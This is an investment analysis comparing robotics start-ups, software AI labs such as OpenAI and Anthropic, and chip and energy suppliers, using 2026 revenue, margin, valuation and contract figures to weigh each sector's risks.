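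Hardware protects a start-up only if the start-up can build up its factories and field data faster than a manufacturer can learn AI. This is most plausible in work that no large company automates yet, such as handling flexible cables on an assembly line. The argument is much weaker for companies that sell only robot software, because they have no factories or suppliers of their own to protect them.

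### Methods that carry over from language models

Language models improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more data and computing power. If robot models follow the same pattern, money spent on data should reliably produce more capable robots. Investors who buy shares before that happens could do as well as the early backers of OpenAI.

The main technical link between software AI and robotics is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements. Developers build it on a model already trained on internet data, so the robot doesn't need to learn from scratch what a cup is. Older robots followed fixed rules, and moving a production line by a few centimetres could stop them.

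Sapphire Ventures cites GEN-1, a model that the start-up Generalist introduced in April 2026. It raised average success on a set of common test tasks from 64% to 99% after only an hour of robot data. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can do a task correctly 59% of the time after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, or 83% of the time with a few more minutes of data. Sapphire also cites Physical Intelligence's π0.7, which folds laundry, packs boxes and operates coffee machines on different robot bodies. Bessemer Venture Partners cites EgoScale, a February 2026 study in which robots' performance rose predictably with the amount of training data.

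Investors disagree about how far along the technology is. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "the ChatGPT moment for physical AI is here" and named driverless taxis among the first to benefit, according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). Bessemer Venture Partners compares the field to GPT-2.5, a stage some years before ChatGPT, when models were promising but not yet reliable.

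Some argue that factories and other customers need robots that succeed 99.9% of the time. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day fails ten times a day at a 99% success rate and once a day at 99.9%. If a person has to clear up after each failure, that difference could decide whether the robot saves any labour. Lisa Yan, a founder who used to work at Waymo, told Bessemer that this last gain in reliability takes longer than most people realise.

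The other obstacle is a lack of data. Bessemer estimated that there were about 300,000 hours of recordings of robots handling objects, compared with roughly a billion hours of video on the internet. It expects the industry to spend more than $3 billion over two years to collect more, and concludes that "capital is the moat". But $3 billion is less than a fifth of what Waymo raised in a single round, so Google or Nvidia could easily pay it. Google DeepMind's robot models already run on machines from three robot makers, and Nvidia gives away a robot model that any company can adapt.

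Investors in start-ups also disagree about who would profit. Kevin Spain of Emergence Capital, which has backed Physical Intelligence, told Business Insider that Physical Intelligence is building a model that any robot maker will be able to attach to its hardware. Bessemer Venture Partners thinks this will probably happen, but not before 2028. Until then, it prefers companies that supply the whole robot and adapt it to one kind of work.

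This argument also conflicts with the one about field data. Bessemer report that Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model that learned mostly from internet video, picked up and placed objects correctly 80% of the time after 62 hours of robot data. If robots can learn from so little, newcomers can catch up quickly, and a company's years of field records won't protect it much. Those records are a strong defence only if robots need a lot of them, which would make progress slower and more expensive. Start-ups could still have both fast progress and protection from competitors if robots learn general skills from little data but need long experience with a particular job to succeed 99.9% of the time.

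### Cheaper parts and more researchers

Robots used to be too expensive for most jobs even when they worked. Sapphire Ventures writes that motors, sensors and onboard computers now cost about a tenth of what they did, largely because makers of electric cars and smartphones buy similar parts in huge numbers. Mike Winn, who runs the drone-software company DroneDeploy, told Bessemer Venture Partners that the price of ground robots for construction sites has dropped from $100,000 to under $15,000 in a few years. At lower prices, robots can pay for themselves in more jobs, and start-ups need less money to build their first ones.

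However, if anyone can buy the parts for a good robot cheaply, owning the design protects a company less, and its advantage must come from its software, its data or its skill at keeping robots running. Large manufacturers can buy the same parts, usually at a better price. Cheaper parts favour start-ups only if a lack of money was the main thing holding them back and they can find new uses for robots faster than large companies.

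One argument for investing in robotics is that few researchers can build these systems, so the companies that hire them will pull ahead. Bessemer looked at American robotics companies that are at most five years old and have raised at least $30 million. It found that 43% of their founders have doctorates and nearly half come from Stanford, MIT, Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon. The firm expects these teams to attract money, then customers and data, until a handful of companies lead the market. Business Insider reports that engineers who have deployed machines are also moving into robotics from Tesla, Waymo and Amazon.

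Andreessen Horowitz sees a different shortage. It argues in *Robotics Needs Fewer Roboticists* that the technology has advanced quickly but real deployments "remain stubbornly rare", and that the field needs more people who care about customers and reliability. Large manufacturers employ many such people, so start-ups would have the advantage only if research talent is scarcer than they are and the researchers stay. Investors can also profit if a large company buys the start-up, as Amazon did with the self-driving-car company Zoox, but the large company then owns the business.

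### Labour shortages, defence and China

Another argument for robotics is that labor shortages create demand. An employer who can't find staff loses output, so a robot that fills the gap is worth buying even if it is no cheaper than a person. Sapphire Ventures cites forecasts that 1.9 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled through 2033 and that the country will be short of about 350,000 nurses by 2038. It also reports that 92% of construction firms have trouble hiring.

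Shortages like these may be weaker evidence of what employers would pay for a robot than they seem. An employer can usually fill a post by offering more money. If it leaves the post empty instead, the work is probably not worth the higher wage to it, so it won't pay that much for a robot either.

Start-ups gain most where existing machines can't do the work that is needed and customers can keep the equipment they have. Bedrock Robotics, for example, adds its self-driving system to excavators that contractors already own. It will do well if contractors prefer this to buying a self-driving excavator from Caterpillar.

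Military customers care less about wages. Bessemer Venture Partners argues that armed forces place large orders, tend to renew them and fear falling behind an enemy more than overspending. The firm predicts that the first robotics companies to list at more than $50 billion will be in defence. Investors already value defence robotics start-ups more highly. In 2025 their median post-money valuation at Series A was $105 million, compared with $50 million for other robotics start-ups.

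Defence may be the strongest case for start-ups over established companies, because armies want large numbers of cheap drones, while traditional arms makers have specialised in small numbers of expensive aircraft and ships. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, reached a valuation of $60 billion in March 2026. The factories these start-ups are building will pay off only if governments keep buying enough from them, including in peacetime.

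One argument for investing in robotics is that the United States must compete with China, for reasons of both security and data. Casado and Neuberger (2025) write in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, another a16z publication, that China overtook the United States in robots per person in 2021. They argue that the country with more robots gathers more data, which makes its robots better and leads it to install still more. They conclude that America and its allies must build their own industry soon or may never catch up. Sarah Guo of the venture firm Conviction, the first backer of a home-robot start-up, told Business Insider that she invests partly because the United States needs robots.

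A country may need an industry even if investors don't make money from it. Western start-ups will benefit if their governments buy from them or keep out Chinese robots, which are already much cheaper. Casado and Neuberger ask mainly for lighter regulation and cooperation with Germany, Japan and South Korea. Lighter regulation would help both new and old companies, and cooperation would bring in established manufacturers such as Japan's Harmonic Drive, which makes precision gears for robot joints.

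Western companies must also be able to get parts while the rivalry with China lasts. Casado and Neuberger acknowledge that American robot makers almost always depend on Chinese suppliers, and one Chinese gear maker charges 30% to 50% less than its German and Japanese competitors. China can also block deals between foreign companies. According to Stanciuc, its regulators stopped Japan's SoftBank from buying the robotics business of Switzerland's ABB for $5.4 billion.

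## The case for software AI

The main argument for keeping most of one's money in software AI is that its sales can grow faster than anyone can build robots. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Over a full year, that increase would come to about $62 billion. To match it, a company renting out robots for $15,000 a year each would need about 4.2 million more of them at work, roughly four times the fleet Amazon has built since it bought Kiva in 2012.

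### What it costs to serve one more customer

Once an AI lab loads a finished model onto its servers, customers all over the world can use it the same day on computers they already own. A robot company has to build each machine, ship it, fit it into the customer's workplace and repair it when it wears out. Most of this work grows in proportion to the number of orders.

Software AI still costs money to deliver, because every answer uses computing time. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI spent $3.5 billion, mainly on running its models, to earn $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, was therefore 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's margin at about 44% in the second quarter, before the company had published its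 accounts. Established subscription software companies often keep 70% or more, and a good hardware company can match the two labs' margins.

The advantage of software AI labs is mostly speed and flexibility. They can rent servers that someone else built. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. If one product disappoints, a lab can run another on the same servers, whereas if a customer cancels a warehouse robot, its maker has to collect it and find another warehouse that needs the same job done.

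Mistakes cost less in software than in robotics. O’Shei (2026) disputes an investor's claim that general models will do for hardware what language models did for business software in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics*. If a language model gets a summary wrong, someone rereads the draft, but if a robot arm misjudges the friction of a parcel, the conveyor stops and workers have to step in. Enough of these interruptions can cancel out the savings on wages. For example, a ten-minute stop on a line with 50 workers wastes more than eight hours of paid time.

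Software mistakes are usually easier to catch and undo than a robot's, which helps explain why programming became such a large market for AI early on. A programmer can test faulty code before any customer sees it and can restore the old version in seconds. This advantage is smaller for AI agents that send emails or make payments, since nobody rereads those before they take effect. But most office mistakes still don't break a machine or injure anyone.

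### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's latest quarterly figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic's come mostly from its IPO prospectus. OpenAI's 2025 revenue is from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic's is from *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic's most recent run-rate revenue is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

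| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since April–June 2026 | almost 50% | 47% |
| Growth since July–September 2025 | almost threefold | twelvefold |
| Run-rate revenue | about $50 billion (end of September 2026) | about $81 billion (31 October 2026) |
| Adjusted operating result, July–September 2026 | loss of 109% of revenue | profit of 15% of revenue |
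| Gross margin | 39% (January–March 2026) | about 44% (April–June 2026, PitchBook's estimate) |

Four times the quarterly revenue would be $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic. The run-rates are well above those figures because sales were still rising as the quarter ended. Run-rates can also mislead. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that the $50 billion OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before.

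Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If the proportion was the same in the third quarter, they accounted for about $8 billion, more than Anthropic's $7 billion lead over OpenAI. Counting only Anthropic's share of those sales could make the lead much smaller, though it would disappear only if that share were about a seventh.

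OpenAI is still losing billions of dollars. It spent $34 billion in 2025, $21 billion more than it earned, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, but revenue grew faster, so the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) puts the second-quarter loss without the adjustments at $12.3 billion and reports that OpenAI expects to break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

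Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third, partly because it bought computing capacity at short notice, which costs more. Without $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue. The adjusted figure of 15% of revenue excludes both those charges and employees' pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders.

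Optimists see the losses as spending on growth. In the first quarter, OpenAI had $2.2 billion left after the direct cost of serving its customers, then spent $8.6 billion on research and development. On this view, OpenAI is using a profitable service to fund its next products. But the labs can't stop paying for new models without losing their customers. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Research spending is therefore closer to a running cost than to a one-time investment in a factory that lasts twenty years.

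Anthropic's figures suggest that a lab can cover its computing costs. Early in 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training new models. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08.

### Applications and older software

Sales have also grown very quickly at some start-ups that build applications on top of the labs' models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, said in November 2025 that its run-rate revenue had passed $1 billion. The Swedish company Lovable, whose customers create apps by describing them, announced a run-rate of $200 million the same month, a year after it launched its product. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, announced a run-rate of $100 million in August 2025.

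These companies reach customers over the internet, as the labs do, but they usually pay a lab each time a customer uses the lab's model. Their gross margins therefore depend partly on the lab's prices, and the lab may also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

Investors in Anysphere did well anyway. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI earlier in the year, confirmed that it intended to buy Anysphere, then about four years old, for $60 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic listed in November 2026, five years after its founding, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both timelines fit easily within a venture fund's ten-year life.

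Software AI is a different investment from older subscription software, as the fall in software shares early in 2026 showed. AI agents threaten software companies that charge per user, but they bring more revenue to labs that charge by the amount of work their models do. If one agent replaces four of the five people in a billing department, the maker of the billing software loses four of its five licences there, while the lab gains a customer that runs its model all day.

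The number of companies paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Its net revenue retention was 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were paying nine times what they had paid a year earlier, though many of them had started small.

Lorica doubts that the rest of office work will follow programming. Companies often order more code when it gets cheaper, but an insurer doesn't get more claims by processing them faster. If he is right, the labs' growth could slow once most programmers have switched to AI, even if the models keep improving.

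### Whether general models will absorb robotics

Some investors expect the large labs to take over robotics as well. Companies used to build separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions, but a single general model now does all three. Developers already build robot models on top of general ones, so a lab with the best general model starts ahead and needs to add only the skills specific to moving things.

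The labs can afford the roughly $3 billion that Bessemer Venture Partners expects the whole robotics industry to spend on data over two years. Anthropic generated about $3.45 billion in free cash flow in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's research budget for a single quarter was more than twice Bessemer's figure.

As with the argument about field data, much depends on how long robots need to practise. The lab will come out ahead if a few hours are enough, but a specialist can stay ahead if each job takes years of experience on real machines, however good the lab's model is at everything else.

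OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019 but later closed its robotics team. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained in 2021 that robotics lacked the data available in other fields. The company went on to invest in robot start-ups, including Physical Intelligence, and by early 2025 it was hiring for a new robotics team.

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a lab extending its general model to robots. In March 2025 it introduced Gemini Robotics, built on Gemini 2.0, the model behind its chatbot at the time. A version released that September could look up information on the web and plan a task in words before moving. DeepMind can use most improvements to Gemini in its robots too, whereas a start-up has to train a comparable model itself or wait for someone else to release one.

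Amazon develops robots mainly for its own warehouses. In August 2024 it hired the founders of Covariant, a start-up that trained models for warehouse robots, and licensed the company's technology. In July 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, a model that directs robot traffic and, by Amazon's account, cuts travel time by 10%.

Meta set up a humanoid robot team in early 2025. That September, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said Meta wanted to license its robot software to other manufacturers, much as Google does with Android for phones. Physical Intelligence and Skild AI hope to sell to the same manufacturers.

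The AI labs' robotics projects threaten start-ups that sell only models more than those that make robots. A robot maker could rent its software from whichever lab offers the best, and competition among Google, Meta and others would keep the price down. The labs also have a reason not to hurry into robotics. Anthropic has been paying extra for computing capacity at short notice, so any capacity it used for robots would have to earn more than it does in coding.

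### The bill for computing

Critics reply that software AI now needs a lot of capital. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in before it can cover its own costs. That shortfall is more than three times what robotics companies worldwide raised from 2019 to 2025, by PitchBook's count.

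Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and it expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $108 billion a year, a third more than its run-rate revenue in October. At its third-quarter growth rate, its run-rate revenue would reach $108 billion within a few months. But if growth stopped, its sales could not cover this spending.

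Many of these contracts are also hard to get out of. Tully counts seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, and 70% of that value is non-cancellable. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. A robot company with an expensive factory faces the same mismatch between fixed costs and uncertain orders, though on a far smaller scale.

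Anthropic has time to adjust because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing added more. Its computing bill is therefore more a risk if demand slows than a sign of current trouble.

### How long a lead lasts

A lab's lead can disappear within months. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI earned more than twice as much as Anthropic, but by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it. Software is so easy to deliver that a lab can reach every customer at once, and so can its rivals. A programmer can switch models by changing a setting, whereas a factory may have to rebuild part of its line to change robots.

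Competition is also pushing prices down. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Terra model by 20% and its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. 张 attributes the cuts partly to pressure from Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run. Lorica expects more companies to use such models for at least some of their work.

So far, customers have used enough extra AI to make up for lower prices. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts reduced that growth by about $600 million, or a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Bloomberg, as cited by Dina, lists price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. The risk for investors is that prices keep falling while usage grows more slowly.

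### Who can buy the winners

A few companies hold most of software AI's value, and ordinary venture funds mostly missed the chance to buy shares in them cheaply. PitchBook analysed Anthropic before its listing at a valuation of $965 billion. The hypothetical $100 million fund described earlier needed one company to return 43 times the fund's investment. If it had invested in Anthropic at that valuation, it would have needed the company's value to exceed $41 trillion.

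The labs' success is a good argument for having invested in 2021, but it is little help to a small fund choosing investments now. Such a fund can back new application companies that a lab might copy, or look for fields where prices are lower and no lab is far ahead yet. Robotics attracts some of these funds for that reason, even if their managers think software AI is the better business.

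## The case for chips and energy

Investors who can't tell whether software AI or robots will do better can invest in the chips and energy that both need. These are in short supply. Anthropic paid extra to get computing capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, and the biggest makers of gas turbines have already sold most of what they can build for years ahead. Suppliers can profit from these shortages whichever AI lab leads. Chip start-ups and energy start-ups each raised about as much venture money that quarter as robot companies did.

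Chip and energy start-ups have to compete with Nvidia and the large power companies for this spending. Almost all the big customers are in software AI, so an investor in these suppliers is still betting on that sector's growth.

### What chip start-ups offer against Nvidia

Nvidia took in $215.9 billion in the financial year to January 2026 and kept about 71% of it after the cost of making its products. A start-up could charge much less for a comparable chip and still earn a good margin. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) can both train models and run finished ones, which is called inference. Most of the start-ups concentrate on inference, because a customer needs the new chip to run only a few models and so has less software to rewrite.

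A language model generates its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the processor has to read the model's stored numbers from memory. If those numbers take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the speed of a recent Nvidia GPU, a single user gets at most 80 fragments a second. The GPU can use each read to serve many users at once, which keeps down the cost of each answer but doesn't make any answer faster.

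Cerebras Systems, a Californian company, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate with memory on the chip itself, where reading data is thousands of times faster. Groq, also Californian, relies on on-chip memory too. The extra speed matters most for coding tools and AI agents, which may write thousands of words before the user sees a result. But the memory on each chip is limited. One Cerebras chip holds 44 gigabytes, so the 100-gigabyte model would need three.

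Etched concentrates on reducing heat. The company says its calculating circuits run at less than half the usual voltage (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). The energy a circuit uses rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves about three quarters of the energy in each calculation. More circuits can then work at once before the chip overheats. But low voltage normally slows circuits down, and Etched has not disclosed how its circuits work.

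Specialised chips are risky because they take years to design and AI models change faster than that. Etched set out to make chips for specific models and later switched to a design that runs many kinds of model.

Ayar Labs sells optical links between chips. A large model runs on many processors that constantly exchange results, usually over copper wires. At high speeds an electrical signal fades within a metre or two, and sending it further takes a lot of power. Ayar Labs puts a tiny converter next to the processor to turn the signal into light, which travels much further through glass fibre. Its links can work with anyone's processors, so the company doesn't have to beat Nvidia. Nvidia, AMD and Intel have all invested in Ayar Labs, which brings it closer than the other companies discussed here to the ideal of selling to everybody.

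### Chip valuations and sales

The table uses Cerebras's revenue forecast from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) and Etched's contract total from ChinaTechNews' *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026).

| Company | Valuation | Revenue or orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | $23 billion (February 2026, before it listed) | $940–960 million forecast for 2026 |
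| Groq | $6.9 billion (September 2025) | about $500 million forecast for 2025 |
| Etched | $21 billion (August 2026) | more than $1 billion in contracts, first delivery in July 2026 |
| MatX | undisclosed; raised $500 million in February 2026 | none yet, first shipments planned for 2027 |
| Ayar Labs | $3.75 billion (March 2026) | undisclosed |

Cerebras has the most commercial results to show. Its February valuation was about 24 times the revenue it expects for 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that third-quarter revenue, on the company's preferred measure, rose 70% in a year to $230.9 million. The adjusted operating loss was 14% of revenue, better than the 24% the company had forecast, but it excludes $155.1 million of employees' pay in shares, equal to two thirds of the quarter's revenue.

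Cerebras also gives its major customers warrants, rights to buy its shares at a set price, which work like a discount paid in shares. Under accounting rules, the company had to subtract $36.4 million for them in the quarter, which is the main reason its official revenue was lower, at $210.8 million. Other shareholders bear the cost if the customers use their warrants.

Etched's valuation rose much faster than its sales. In July, the company raised $300 million at a $10.3 billion valuation (Reuters, *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation*, 2026), which had doubled in seven months (Dina, *Etched raises $300M at a $10.3B valuation, SK Hynix in*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, it raised $700 million at a $21 billion valuation. Etched announced that round in the same press release as the delivery of its first rack of chips.

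The trading firm Jane Street received that rack and also led the August round. It had tested the hardware, so it knew more than most investors do about a young chip company. It also benefits as a customer if Etched has enough money to keep supplying it. The new shares made up only about 3% of Etched. Jane Street had already co-led the round for MatX, a rival founded by former Google chip engineers, so it doesn't depend on Etched's success.

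Groq's investors got their money back even though Groq didn't beat Nvidia. In 2025 Groq reportedly cut its revenue forecast for the year from more than $2 billion to about $500 million. That December Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other leaders, reportedly for $20 billion, almost three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. The chip maker Marvell also agreed that month to buy Celestial AI, a competitor of Ayar Labs, for $3.25 billion plus later payments that depend on sales.

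These deals are good evidence that a chip start-up can pay off for a venture fund. They are weaker evidence that suppliers are a safe investment whichever AI companies succeed, since the outcome depended on one or two rich companies wanting the technology. Google and Amazon design their own processors, which AI labs rent in large numbers, so AI companies can get the computing power they need without buying from a start-up.

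### Power that can arrive soon

A very large data-centre site can draw a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. The companies that want to supply this power promise it for very different dates.

| Company | Technology | Large round or listing | Leading customer | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Power | home batteries | $1 billion at a $4 billion valuation (October 2025) | Texan households | already operating |
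| Boom Supersonic | gas turbines | $300 million (December 2025) | Crusoe, 1,210 MW of turbines | planned from 2027 |
| Fervo Energy | geothermal | listed in 2026 at $27 a share | Google, 396 MW | first 33 MW since September 2026, Google's from 2028 |
| X-energy | fission | $700 million (November 2025) | Amazon, more than 5,000 MW by 2039 | planned for the early 2030s |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | fusion | $1 billion (July 2026) | Google, 200 MW | planned for the early 2030s |
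| Helion | fusion | $500 million at a $15.5 billion valuation (June–September 2026) | Microsoft, 50 MW | "initial operations" in 2028, full power later |

Batteries are the quickest to install. They store electricity rather than generate it, but a power grid needs its full capacity for only a few hours on the hottest and coldest days. Batteries that charge at night and discharge in those hours let the same grid serve more customers. Base Power installs batteries in people's homes, sells them electricity and uses the stored power to help the Texas grid. It therefore earns money from ordinary customers and depends on data centres only indirectly, because they make spare grid capacity more valuable.

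Gas turbines can run day and night and the technology is old, but factory space limits how many can be built. GE Vernova, one of three companies that dominate the market for large turbines, said in December 2025 that its order book stretched into 2029. This gave an opening to Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and adapted the engine design into a 42-megawatt generator. Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI companies, ordered 29. But the large manufacturers are expanding their factories, and customers who came to Boom to avoid the wait may go back to them when it gets shorter.

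Fervo Energy has made the most progress with a new source of power. It drills wells into hot rock, cracks the rock between them and pumps water through the cracks to bring up heat. The company announced that the first unit of its Cape Station plant in Utah began selling power under contract on 30 September 2026, one day before the deadline, after 23 months of construction. Two more units of the same size should follow by January 2027, and another 400 MW in 2028.

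Fervo has shown that it can build Cape Station, but not yet what the plant's electricity will cost over its lifetime. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, found that the plant generated 726 megawatt-hours in September, according to official US statistics. That is less than a full day's output from one 33-megawatt unit, because the plant had only just started. At Fervo's older pilot project in Nevada, the temperature of the water coming up fell from 173°C in November 2025 to 167°C the following May. Pumps and other equipment at the wells used about a third of the power the pilot could have generated. Fervo built the pilot for experiments and kept changing how it ran, so these figures don't predict Cape Station's performance. But a commercial plant has to stay hot for about 30 years, and no commercial plant of this type has yet run for a full year.

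Fervo has 1,054 MW under binding contracts, 32 times what its first unit produces. Google's share could grow from 396 MW to a gigawatt, according to Griffith's *Fervo Signed a Landmark Google Contract* (2026). The announcement lifted Fervo's shares 20.7%, although the company had widening losses and hardly any revenue, according to Holloway's *Fervo shares jump 20.7% on largest-ever Google geothermal deal claim* (2026). Even after the jump, the shares were 34% below their listing price on 2 September. They rose 26.1% on 9 November, when the company reported results, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026). The contract didn't make Fervo a steady investment, even though Google is a reliable customer.

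### Fission and fusion

Fission already powers today's nuclear plants, but X-energy still has to show that it can build small 80-megawatt reactors cheaply enough and win regulatory approval for each site. Amazon is an investor and a customer, and Jane Street led X-energy's November 2025 round too. Amazon's target of more than 5,000 MW by 2039 would require dozens of reactors, most of which will need separate financing.

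Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. No company has yet produced more electricity from it than its machine consumed, but investment is rising. The industry's trade association counted $4.48 billion of new funding in the year to July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026), 69% more than the year before (Marshall, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, 2026). Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes investors' interest to AI's need for clean power around the clock.

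Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised the most, $4 billion in total, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its test machine, SPARC, should release more than ten times the energy used to heat its fuel. The company's chief executive told Trabish in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026) that SPARC is about 80% complete. SPARC will not supply electricity, but the company promises a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that will do so in the early 2030s. Experts disagree about how soon fusion can become a business.

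Helion promised power sooner than its competitors, and its valuation rose from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to $15.5 billion in June 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). Investors added more money in September, even as doubts grew about whether it would meet the date in its contract with Microsoft (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

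Helion used to predict on its website that its first plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had replaced this with a promise of undefined "initial operations" that year. A Helion executive said that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 MW in 2028. By her account, the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, so Helion might meet the deadline while delivering little or no power.

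Some physicists doubt that the design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Helion's prototype would probably lose more energy than its fusion reactions produce. Karl Lackner doubts Helion's assumption that the fuel can stay much hotter than the electrons around it. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than older estimates allow. Its prototype has reached 150 million degrees, but that doesn't settle the dispute over how much energy the machine gets back.

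Orion alone can't justify Helion's valuation. Even if the plant ran without a break and sold power at an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, it would take in about $44 million a year. The valuation is about 350 times that, so Helion's investors must expect many more plants.

### The same customers as software AI

Robots have so far added very little to demand for data-centre chips and power. Cerebras has chip contracts with OpenAI, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, and Etched lists AI labs and cloud companies among its customers. The largest power contracts come from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Even a million robots drawing 500 watts each around the clock would use only 500 MW, half as much as a single one-gigawatt data-centre site.

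If software AI stopped growing, these suppliers would suffer too. Cerebras, for example, had a $26 billion backlog of orders at the end of September, about 27 times its expected 2026 revenue, and a significant part of it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't yet cover its costs, so it will have to pay for some of those chips with money from investors. A fund that owns shares in both companies therefore gets little diversification from holding the two.

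The new contract with Microsoft should help Cerebras, although the company does not expect revenue from it until 2027. Wheatley notes concerns that Cerebras's recent deals are small, since its backlog grew only from the $25 billion reported in August to $26 billion in September. But the September figure probably excludes the Microsoft contract, which Cerebras signed in October.

Once a power plant is running, it can sell to anyone on the grid, perhaps at a lower price, whereas an inference chip is useless for anything but AI. For example, Google accounts for 396 MW, or 38%, of Fervo's contracted power, and Californian utilities have signed for much of the rest.

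### How a spending cut would reach a supplier

A small change in AI's growth rate can cause a large change in chip orders, because customers buy new chips mainly to add capacity. Suppose an AI company runs 10 gigawatts of data centres, expects usage to rise 50% next year and plans to add 5 gigawatts. A chip start-up expects to sell it $1 billion of processors. Then the AI company lowers its forecast to 30% and adds only 3 gigawatts. Its business is still growing fast, but it needs 40% fewer new chips, and the start-up's sales to it could fall to $600 million.

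If the AI company spreads the cut evenly, the start-up's sales drop to $600 million. If making the chips costs half their price, and engineers and the next design cost $400 million regardless of sales, the start-up loses $100 million instead of making the $100 million profit it had planned. At 20 times revenue, its valuation falls from $20 billion to $12 billion, and investors would probably stop paying that multiple for a company that had just missed its sales plan.

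The cut may not be spread evenly across suppliers. If the AI company has orders with Nvidia for 3 gigawatts that it can't cancel, the start-up could lose the entire $1 billion. Small suppliers are especially exposed if customers came to them because they couldn't get enough from Nvidia. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts that long waits for GPUs create an opportunity for his company. The waits are a good reason to expect sales now, but those sales would be among the first at risk if the waits got shorter.

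The cut would affect a power start-up later. Its finished plants keep earning as long as the customer honours a long contract, and Google can pay out of its advertising income. But banks rarely lend for a new type of power station until someone has agreed to buy the electricity, so the start-up stops growing if data-centre companies stop signing contracts. Fervo and Helion are exposed to this risk because most of Fervo's value and all of Helion's depends on plants that don't exist yet.

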